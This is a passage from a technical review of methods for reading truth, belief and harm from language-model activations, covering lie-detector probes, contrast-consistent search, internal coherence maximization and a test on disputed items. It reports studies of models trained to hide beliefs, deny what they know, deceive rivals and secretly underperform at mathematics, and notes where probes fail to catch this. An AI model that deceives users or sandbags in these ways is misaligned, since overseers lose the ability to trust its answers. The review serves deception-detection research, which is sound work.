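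The third class removes only part of the mismatch. Labels for the real cities, medicines and words still came from databases. If a model had wrongly learned that a drug treats angina, the training set would label that statement false even though the model holds it true. The probe's confidence is also measured against the databases, since the method guarantees how often its answer will include the database's label. Invented names also look unusual, so the direction for "neither" may partly detect unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want further checks on whether made-up names are a good substitute for ordinary ignorance.

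Many researchers ask the model first. When Gilg and colleagues tested their preference probe on true and false statements, they used only those that both models had answered correctly all three times. The labels then fit the models' answers, but only because the researchers again discarded the disputed items.

### Lies and the beliefs behind them

By the usual definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false, so anyone who labels a reply as a lie is making a claim about the model's beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways such claims go wrong.

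One mistake is to treat a trained reflex as a lie. Fine-tuning can teach a model to give wrong answers to users with a certain name, and the model may then give those answers without trying to make anyone believe them. The same doubt applies to Mallen and colleagues' models, which made errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt.

Role-play is another source of error. In one prompt from MASK, the honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has an incident to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction.

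A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, the answer "I am Qwen" was mistaken but honest.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that solving this by first verifying the model's belief is circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher has to detect the lie in some other way. Any collection of verified lies therefore contains only lies that somebody could already detect in at least one setting, and it leaves out the lies for which a new detector would be most useful.

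Cooney and colleagues accepted this limit and used the models' written reasoning instead. They gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a prompt describing a secret behavior, had them respond to about 2,000 questions, and discarded responses whose reasoning did not clearly show the relevant belief. They then fine-tuned the models on the remaining responses without the prompt, which produced 13 test models. One of them believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when the user asks what gender it believes they are, it reasons that it should deny knowing and does so.

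Training on written reasoning might only teach a model to write such reasoning. To check, the researchers devised new situations where the belief would matter but nobody mentioned it. Among the models with a secret about the user's gender, the older Qwen version acted on it in 60% of these cases and the newer one in 78%. Models that secretly underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

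The table gives median results for three detectors, first on lies that a model was prompted to tell and then on the 13 test models. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
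| Probe read at the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUC of 0.75 means it still usually scored a lie above an honest answer. Much of its failure came from a cutoff that no longer suited the model. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, because the reasoning is only probable evidence of a belief. A language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

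Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid some of these difficulties by choosing whose belief counts. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled the assistant's answer to each question five times and discarded questions it got wrong. Then they had three models answer as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters who deny basic facts. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though the statement fits the character. The paper defends this choice on safety grounds, because the user receives the same falsehood whatever the reason.

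These labels let them examine what earlier probes had learned. In the first test, each true answer followed the normal assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually ranked the two answers in the wrong order.

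Part of the explanation seems to be that the probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In another test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes scored two answers, "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate "[11]" as more truthful, although only its brackets were correct. A model's training rewards both honesty and following instructions, and a probe's training data rarely separates the two. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which following the instructions meant giving a false answer. The resulting probe reached an AUC of 0.98 when the answers shared a character prompt and 1.00 on the brackets test, although the new examples were designed with that kind of test in mind.

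Discarding those questions limits what this success can show, because on every remaining question the assistant's belief matches both the facts and what most educated people would say. A probe could track any of the three and get the same score. Testing whether it tracks the assistant's belief would require questions that the model confidently and consistently gets wrong.

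## Finding a concept without human labels

Questions that a model confidently gets wrong are hard to label, because the labeler has to know what the model represents as true. Unsupervised methods avoid this problem by searching a model's activations or predictions, without labels, for a pattern that the wanted concept should have, such as giving opposite answers to a statement and its negation. This keeps annotators' mistakes out of the training targets, and it might even find a concept that no person could label correctly. But labels also determine which concept a method finds. Without them, it may find anything else in the data that has the same pattern.

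### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early and influential method. For each of a set of yes-or-no questions, the researcher writes one text that answers Yes (x⁺) and one that answers No (x⁻), and records the model's activations at the end of each. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, the researcher subtracts the average Yes activation from each Yes text's activation, and the average No activation from each No text's activation.

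A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true. Training reduces the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second part, the confidence term, pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. The probe's answer is Yes if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

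For the question "Are cats mammals?", the probe might give 0.9 to the Yes text and 0.2 to the No text. The consistency term is then (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04. For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", it might give 0.1 to Yes and 0.9 to No, so the terms are 0 and 0.01. The average loss over the two questions is 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always answers 0.5.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted to give each answer half the time, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. In UnifiedQA, one of the models, a prompt full of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues note that a prompt with correct answers had a similar effect. The model may therefore only have been reacting to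 an unusual prompt, and the gap may not show that the probe found correct answers the model represented but did not output.

### Other features with the same loss

In the example, swapping the two probabilities for either question reverses the probe's answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged.

| Answer on cats | Answer on the sum | p for cats (Yes text, No text) | p for the sum (Yes text, No text) | Average loss |
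|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.03 |
| No | No | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.03 |
| No | Yes | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.03 |

The loss therefore can't favor the correct answers over any others. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe reproduces that sorting with zero loss. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such sorting, or that training would find it. What CCS finds in practice depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

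To test this, Farquhar and colleagues used movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Many of the CCS probes then separated banana prompts from shed prompts perfectly, and their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. Two simpler methods, one based on the main axis of variation and the other on splitting the data into two clusters, also separated the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment.

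In a more realistic version, the prompt said that Alice was an expert whose answers everybody copied, and then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

The probe may not represent Alice's opinion itself. Both texts in a pair mention the same opinion, so a probe that depended only on that opinion would give both the same score and violate the consistency term. The probe has to combine the opinion with the answer, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice. Another experiment avoids that explanation because Alice gave no opinion on the final text. She only answered a few example questions about the topic of a text, always wrongly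 when the topic was a company because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave her wrong answer on companies. They might have tracked the answer that the examples made likely to come next, but either way they had not found the correct topic.

The human simulator problem extends to any character a model might simulate. The beliefs of a political group, a culture or a famous person can each be consistent under negation, and so can their values. "A moderator would remove this," "a conservative would object to this" and "the assistant would refuse this" can each be true or false of a text, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one of them as the model's own concept of harm.

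In a forum post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems, and 70% confident that the wider family of consistency methods would not either. They also tried to make CCS find the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, using statements that implied that stance, but mostly got inaccurate, inconsistent probes. Most of them still thought there was at least a 90% chance that CCS can find other people's beliefs.

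### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a labeled dataset D by

U(D) = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labeled items) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that a base model assigns to label y_i given the other items and their labels. The sum is high when the labels predict one another, a property Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. The constant α sets the sum's weight.

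They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labelings. Calling both honesty and hacking harmless fits no obvious concept, so those labels predict each other badly. Two labelings remain, each the reverse of the other. ICM can choose between these labelings because people put the word "harmless" in the prompt, and the model's understanding of that word makes claims 2 and 4 more likely to be the true ones. CCS had no way to make such a choice.

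The search starts from a few randomly labeled items, typically eight. At each step, it picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. Researchers can then use the finished labels to train a model or a probe.

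The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on different labels, with CCS probes for comparison. The supplied labels for the first two tasks are the correct answers. The third task asks which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, and its supplied labels come from one annotator per item.

| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
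| Checking mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Helpful and harmless replies (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies for a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. They then used this reward model to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus judged the assistants, and it presumably reflects human preferences itself. In the revised version of the paper, however, with Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the human labels produced the better reward model on average. In the first version, an unsupervised reward model based on Claude 3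 Haiku had beaten its human-supervised counterpart by 75.0% to 72.2%.

### Whether ICM's labels reflect the model's concept

Wen and colleagues say a high score means the labels specify a single coherent concept "according to" the model. The accuracy figures can't establish this, because the correct answers for Alpaca are the majority votes of four people. ICM's 68.0% accuracy means its labels were a better guide to those majority votes than one annotator's labels were.

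Better evidence comes from a comparison in which Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until those labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with the corrupted labels did worse than models prompted with ICM's, which suggests that ICM's errors follow patterns the model had already learned. Those patterns could come from one concept or from several cues.

A base model predicts how a document continues, so it gives high probability to labels that a person writing such a document would use. ICM may therefore find the model's representation of what people call helpful, and a base model has no assistant character whose own standard could compete with it. Wen and colleagues also tested an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, telling the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The method evidently can't find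 a standard that only its user knows, but the test doesn't show which standard its labels did follow.

The search for coherent labels may not be responsible for most of the results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that on Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. The example seems to have shown the model what kind of answer to give. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions uses the answer key, because it requires two replies to a question to have the same label if the key gives them the same one. If the model recognizes one reply as false, it gets the others right automatically. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then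 fell to about 46%, and a user without correct labels could not have known when to stop.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On crowdsourced judgments of everyday behavior, its labels were at least 81% accurate in all four base models. On another benchmark, ICM raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% for commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% for utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models are already capable of moral reasoning. "Accuracy" again means agreement with annotators, and the second benchmark's creators had discarded ambiguous items. One utilitarian item asks whether it is more pleasant to play hide-and-seek with a little brother who giggles or with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. A model that gives the "wrong" answer may lack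 the concept, or it may have the concept but rank the two outcomes differently from the annotators.

### Three harder tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look too good. In most of them, no feature is more prominent than the truth, true and false items are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that remove each of these advantages and used them to test CCS, related probes and bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is a relative of ICM that needs less compute and uses the model's own answers as examples for its next round of answers. They also tested probes trained with correct labels on the easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

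The first challenge added distracting features to solutions to mathematics problems. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

They also used texts with two real features and named the wanted one in the prompt. On political statements, every method followed political leaning when the prompt named it. When the prompt named factual correctness, all but one type of method still followed political leaning more closely. In the Civil Comments data, they asked whether comments were sexually explicit. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. A researcher looking for one kind of harm could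 therefore get a probe for another, and would need labels to discover the mistake.

The second challenge was unbalanced data. The methods had to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones when the training data was 99% or 100% safe, as most real traffic would be. No method that used this data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 in the 8B version. But when every mathematics solution in the training set was wrong, CCS did about as well as it did with balanced data, or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

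For the third, they mixed mathematics solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what should be done. A good truth score should be extreme for the mathematics and intermediate for the political claims. They measured what share of the scores' variance came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that both kinds of text contributed equally. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

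CCS's confidence term makes this problem more likely because it penalizes a probe for outputting 0.5. Someone studying a model's politics might want a strong score on a political claim, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model endorses the claim or whether the claim just sounds like a true statement or resembles a particular group's opinions. Combining many probes, or mixing CCS with labels from the easy task, helped with some of the challenges but did not solve any of them reliably.

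### Safe and harmful statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) apply CCS directly to harm. They wrote pairs of statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" (safe) and "Women are too emotional to lead" (harmful), and made two versions of each statement, one with Yes added and one with No. The CCS probe therefore gives four scores per pair: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with Yes and No, and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one.

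If the probe treats the statements as opposites, agreeing with one should score like rejecting the other. Polar consistency measures the departure from this:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

It should be close to zero, and it is negative when the Yes and No versions favor different statements. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

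CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

With s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89, PC is about 0.001 and CI is 0.17, which Sadiekh and colleagues count as a good result. Replacing each score by one minus itself makes the probe accept the harmful statement and reject the safe one, but leaves PC and CI unchanged. These metrics measure whether the probe separates the statements coherently, but only the accuracy score, which uses the researchers' decision about which statement is harmful, shows which statement the probe accepts.

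The study covered 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in the smaller ones. Instruction-trained models generally did better. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues took pairs in which one statement negates the other and replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". This changed PC and CI by about 0.3 on average in the larger models, far more than the difference between negated and rephrased pairs.

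The control is good evidence that the probes respond to the meaning of "not", not just to an extra word, but much weaker evidence that they respond to harm. The safe statement about women leaders is also more positive, more accurate and closer to what a chatbot would say. A probe for any of these properties would separate the pair, and would fail in the same way once "ttt" had destroyed the contrast. Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest that CCS would find whichever property was most prominent.

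### Where people's judgment comes back in

People choose the statements, and small changes in wording can change what a test measures. Alizadeh and colleagues tested for social bias with statements that various groups have certain rights. "Women have the right to equal pay" can be a moral claim or a description of the law, but rejecting it counts as a failure on either reading. All the models failed less often when the statements used "should have" instead of "have". The models may have been less biased in their ideals, as Alizadeh and colleagues suggest, or they may have treated some of the original statements as false descriptions of the world.

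Someone also has to decide which end of the axis is which. Burns and colleagues tried both directions and reported the more accurate one, and Canavan and colleagues reported the one with the higher AUROC. Choosing this way requires the correct labels and slightly inflates the scores of poor probes. On Alpaca, CCS's 53.0% was the best result across both directions and all layers, so it could easily be due to chance.

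For truth, Burns and colleagues describe a way to use conjunctions to tell, without labels, which of two groups of statements is the true one. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the group that contains such conjunctions is the false one. A similar trick might work for harm, since a message that combines a dangerous request with an innocent one is normally dangerous. But that rule is a judgment about harm, and it fails when the innocent part provides context that makes the whole message acceptable. Labeling a few items that nobody disputes would be simpler and take little effort, but it would settle only which end of the axis is harmful. A probe for toxicity and a probe for illegality might both match those labels.

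Dictionary learning moves the judgment to a later stage. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is the strength of that feature in the text. Training makes the sum close to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. It uses no labels, so the features come without names. To name one, a person or a language model usually reads the texts in which the feature is strongest and describes what they have in common.

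Suppose a feature is strongly active on requests for bomb instructions, moderators' warnings and news reports of an attack. One reader might call it "harm", another "explosives" and a third "things that get reported". All three names fit the texts, and choosing "harm" brings in that reader's concept just as a label would have. Searching thousands of features for the one that best predicts toxicity ratings brings in the raters' concept instead, and has the same weakness as choosing a layer by its accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to an earlier finding that training without supervision apparently can't identify the separate factors behind a dataset. It is safer to treat a name as a hypothesis and test it on texts that fit only one of "harm" and "explosives", such as a question about how a quarry blasts rock or a threat that mentions no weapon.

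## Testing the probe where the candidate concepts disagree

Items on which the annotators and the model disagree can show whether the probe tracks the annotators' concept or the model's own, just as the quarry question separates "explosives" from "harm". Where they agree, a correct score is consistent with either concept.

### The procedure

1. Choose one question, such as "Would it be harmful to answer this request?" Put it to five annotators and, in five separate conversations, to the model. Refusals or choices can replace the model's answers if the researcher uses the same kind of judgment throughout.
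2. Keep the items on which at least four annotators agree and the model gives the same answer at least four times.
3. Sort them into four groups: both say harmful, both say harmless, only the annotators say harmful, and only the model says harmful. The last two groups are the disputed items.
4. Train the probe on the first two groups only. Use held-out items from the same two groups to choose the layer, the weight penalty and the cutoff.
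5. Freeze the probe, run it on the disputed items and record how often it gives the model's answer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a text-encoder baseline, to see which answer the text alone would lead a probe to give.

The probe's training data has to exclude the disputed items because their labels would influence the result. That influence may be why the relevance probes in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* matched human ratings better than the models' own answers did.

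The two kinds of dispute need separate results. A probe that labels every disputed item harmful matches the model on every item that only the model labels harmful and on none that only the annotators do. If the two groups are the same size, its overall agreement with the model is 50%, the same as for a probe that guesses. AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the cutoff. Here, it is the chance that the probe scores an item that only the model labels harmful above one that only the annotators do. It is 1 if the probe always ranks the two as the model does, and 0 if it always ranks them as the annotators do.

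### False disputes

An item where the annotators' rule and the model's rule agree looks disputed if either the annotator or the model misapplies its rule. Suppose the two rules differ on 50 of 1,000 items. A single annotator misapplies the annotators' rule 10% of the time, a single model judgment departs from the model's rule 5% of the time, and the errors are all independent. The table shows what a researcher would find and how a probe that follows the annotators' rule perfectly would do.

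| | One label and one judgment per item | Majority of five labels and five judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent disputes | 176 | 59 |
| Genuine disputes among them | 43 | 50 |
| Apparent disputes on which the probe gives the model's answer | 51% | 14% |

With single labels, a probe that had learned only the annotators' rule would seem to agree equally often with the annotators and the model. Slips by either one make the probe look closer to the other.

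A model can respond differently when it is run again on the same conversation. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), researchers ran three small models five times on the same conversations, in which a user disputes a claim, and labeled how each model responded. The labels were 88.6% to 96.7% stable, depending on the model, even at a setting that keeps random variation low.

Comparing the model with one annotator can also be misleading because what looks like a difference in standards may be no larger than the disagreement between two people. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) had people and a language model judge whether chatbots gave up a correct position under pressure. On 30 items that two people had both labeled, Cohen's kappa was 0.405 to 0.469 between the model and people, and 0.395 between the two people.

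Repeating the labeling can't remove disagreements that come from the instructions. Jia and Mu, who studied how models react to an error inserted into their reasoning, found texts in which the model carried on without mentioning the inserted claim. Under their judge model's prompt, these counted as self-correction, but both human annotators counted them as ignoring the error. Their probe, trained on the judge's labels, matched the judge on 78.1% of held-out texts and people on 66.7% of a separate set of 198, where always giving the most common answer would have matched 60.6%. These overall figures don't show which answer the probe gives where the judge and the people differ.

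### How many disputed items the test needs

If the probe gives the model's answer on a share p of n disputed items, the 95% interval around p extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

in each direction. It is widest at p = 0.5, where 100 items give ±10 percentage points and 400 give ±5. If one item in ten is disputed, finding 400 means screening 4,000. These figures are for the disputed items as a whole, so a separate result for each kind of dispute at the same precision takes that many of each kind.

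Collecting five human labels for each of 4,000 items would require 20,000 labels. The researcher could use fewer by collecting one label per item, comparing it with the model's judgment, and requesting five new labels only where the two disagree. With the slip rates above and 400 genuine disputes, about 850 items would go to the second round, for a total of about 8,200 labels. This method would miss about 56 genuine disputes because a slip made the first label match the model's judgment. The researcher should discard the first label for items in the second round, since a label that disagrees with the model's judgment is unusually likely to be a slip.

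Real examples on which the candidate concepts disagree can be rare, and most may disagree in the same direction. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for answers on which a model's own verdict contradicted the facts. One model gave only 249 suitable answers to 17,856 questions about films. Another gave 1,887 on mathematics, but it endorsed a wrong answer in 1,719 of them and rejected a right one in only 168. Searching borderline texts, such as harmless requests with alarming words, would find disagreements faster, but the result would apply only to texts of that kind.

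### Models built to disagree

The test is easiest to interpret when researchers have built the disagreement into the model. Mallen and colleagues did this with their "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. For instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's output. Mallen and colleagues tested probes on Bob's prompts and scored only the questions that Alice and Bob would answer differently. An AUROC of 1 would mean that the probe's predictions matched the correct answers, and an AUROC of 0 would mean that they matched Bob's.

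Probes in the middle layers mostly gave the correct answers, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The choice of layer could therefore decide the result, and Mallen and colleagues had to make it without looking at Bob's prompts. They used the earliest layer where AUROC minus 0.5, measured on held-out prompts of the training kind, was at least 95% of the best layer's value. When they trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best method still recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

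When the two candidate concepts barely differ, the percentage of the gap that a method recovers can be extreme. The models had trouble learning Bob's errors on questions about capital cities, where the gap was only 0.04 in AUROC and one method's measured recovery was −843%.

### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports the opposite result in a simpler game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change every round.

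With allies, the two possible labels, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes, are always identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. A probe trained on ally prompts to predict the truth is therefore the same probe as one trained on them to predict the prescribed answer.

Reinforcement learning taught Gemma-2-9B to deceive the rival every time. A probe trained on ally prompts then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival prompts at the final layer, so it ranked almost every pair backward. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The two figures always add up to 1 because the two labels are opposites on rival prompts. A probe's AUROCs for the annotators' and the model's labels also add up to 1 on disputed items, where those labels are opposites too.

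The truth was still readable from the activations that gave the 0.006, because a probe trained on both kinds of prompt, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on them. The 0.006 therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The probe that reached 1.000 had about twice as many training examples, and these included rival prompts, so the comparison can't show how much each difference helped.

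The prompt stated the bit, so this probe may have read a retained copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 in that version and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain as copying. However, none of the models in that version reliably deceived rivals.

The ordinary disputed-item test relies on the same ambiguity. Items on which the candidate concepts agree can't favor either one, so other features of the fit decide which concept the probe follows. Jayabahu gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals but not trained to do so. Two probes were fitted to ally examples, the first under one wording of the instructions and the second under another. Under the first wording, both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally prompts. On the same rival prompts,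 their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

A single probe is too little evidence, so the researcher should repeat the test with different training samples, layers and methods, and report the whole range of results. It also helps to then train two more probes on data that includes half of the disputed items, one with the annotators' labels and one with the model's, and to test each on the other half against the same kind of labels. If both do well, the activations contain enough information for both answers, and the first test only showed which one the probe found when its training data left out the disputed items.

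### Truth and the model's own verdict

Lu ran nearly the full procedure on correctness. Four models with at most 14 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem and each question about film casts eight times. When a model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. A pair stayed in the study only if the model gave Yes a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model had seen the question about its belief.

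Lu computed a difference-in-means direction from answers in one subject on which the facts and the model's verdict agreed, then tested it on disputed answers from the other subject. In 91% of the combinations of model, layer and subject, the direction tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. Adding the disputed answers to the training data, labeled by the facts, did not reverse this. The AUC for the model's verdict, averaged over middle and later layers, was still between 0.567 and 0.874 in all eight tests.

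These probes followed the model's verdict even though their labels recorded the facts. But the facts may not have been readable from the activations. If a model is wrong about who played a part, the right name may be no more prominent there than any other. Mallen and colleagues' models, in contrast, represented the right answers and had only learned to give wrong ones. Annotators' judgments of harm are more like those right answers, because a model can often predict them from the text. Both candidate concepts may then be readable, and we can't tell from Lu's result which one a harm probe would follow.

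Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that a model's verdicts on the same answer can also conflict. They collected wrong answers, such as "Hillary Clinton" to a request for a politician born in New York City, and kept only those the model contradicted when asked separately about the person's birthplace and profession. They then had the model continue from the wrong answer and checked whether it retracted the answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and dataset.

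The probes were trained to separate right from wrong answers to general-knowledge questions in other datasets. On the models' own answers, they were poor at separating right from wrong but better at predicting which answers a model would take back. Measures of the model's uncertainty did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes track what the model believes while it is answering.

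Steering supports a connection between the direction and retraction. Shifting the activations at the end of the answer toward "incorrect" raised the retraction rate to over 70%, while the opposite shift nearly eliminated retractions. On the birthplace questions, shifting toward "incorrect" made Llama-3.1-8B retract 93% of its wrong answers and about 87% of its right ones, so the direction evidently affects retraction whether or not the answer is correct.

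"Belief" may still be too strong a word. GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers in the training data, while the test used the models' own mistakes, which were presumably plausible to the models. A probe that measured only an answer's plausibility to the model could produce the same pattern. The study's conclusion also depends heavily on step 1 of the procedure. A researcher who took the model's separate answers about birthplaces as its judgment would conclude that the probe did not follow the model at all.

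Role-play can create a similar conflict. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied truth probes to models playing historical figures such as Darwin. The probes scored claims that the character would have accepted but are now known to be false, such as the claim that light waves travel through an aether. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Training that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. A probe might likewise contradict judgments of harm that a model gave during role-play, because the role had changed little besides the output. The judgments and the activations should therefore come from the same character.

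### Harmful requests and refused requests

A model's judgment that a request is harmful also differs from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the two using four groups of plainly worded requests: harmful ones the model refused, harmless ones it accepted, harmful ones it accepted, and harmless ones it refused.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds to every message. The model has processed the entire request by the first of these tokens, but models refuse harmful requests much less often when researchers leave the markers out, so part of the decision to refuse may form at the markers.

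At each token, Zhao and colleagues located the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster was closer to the accepted harmful requests and which was closer to the refused harmless ones.

| Requests | At the end of the request | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
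| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

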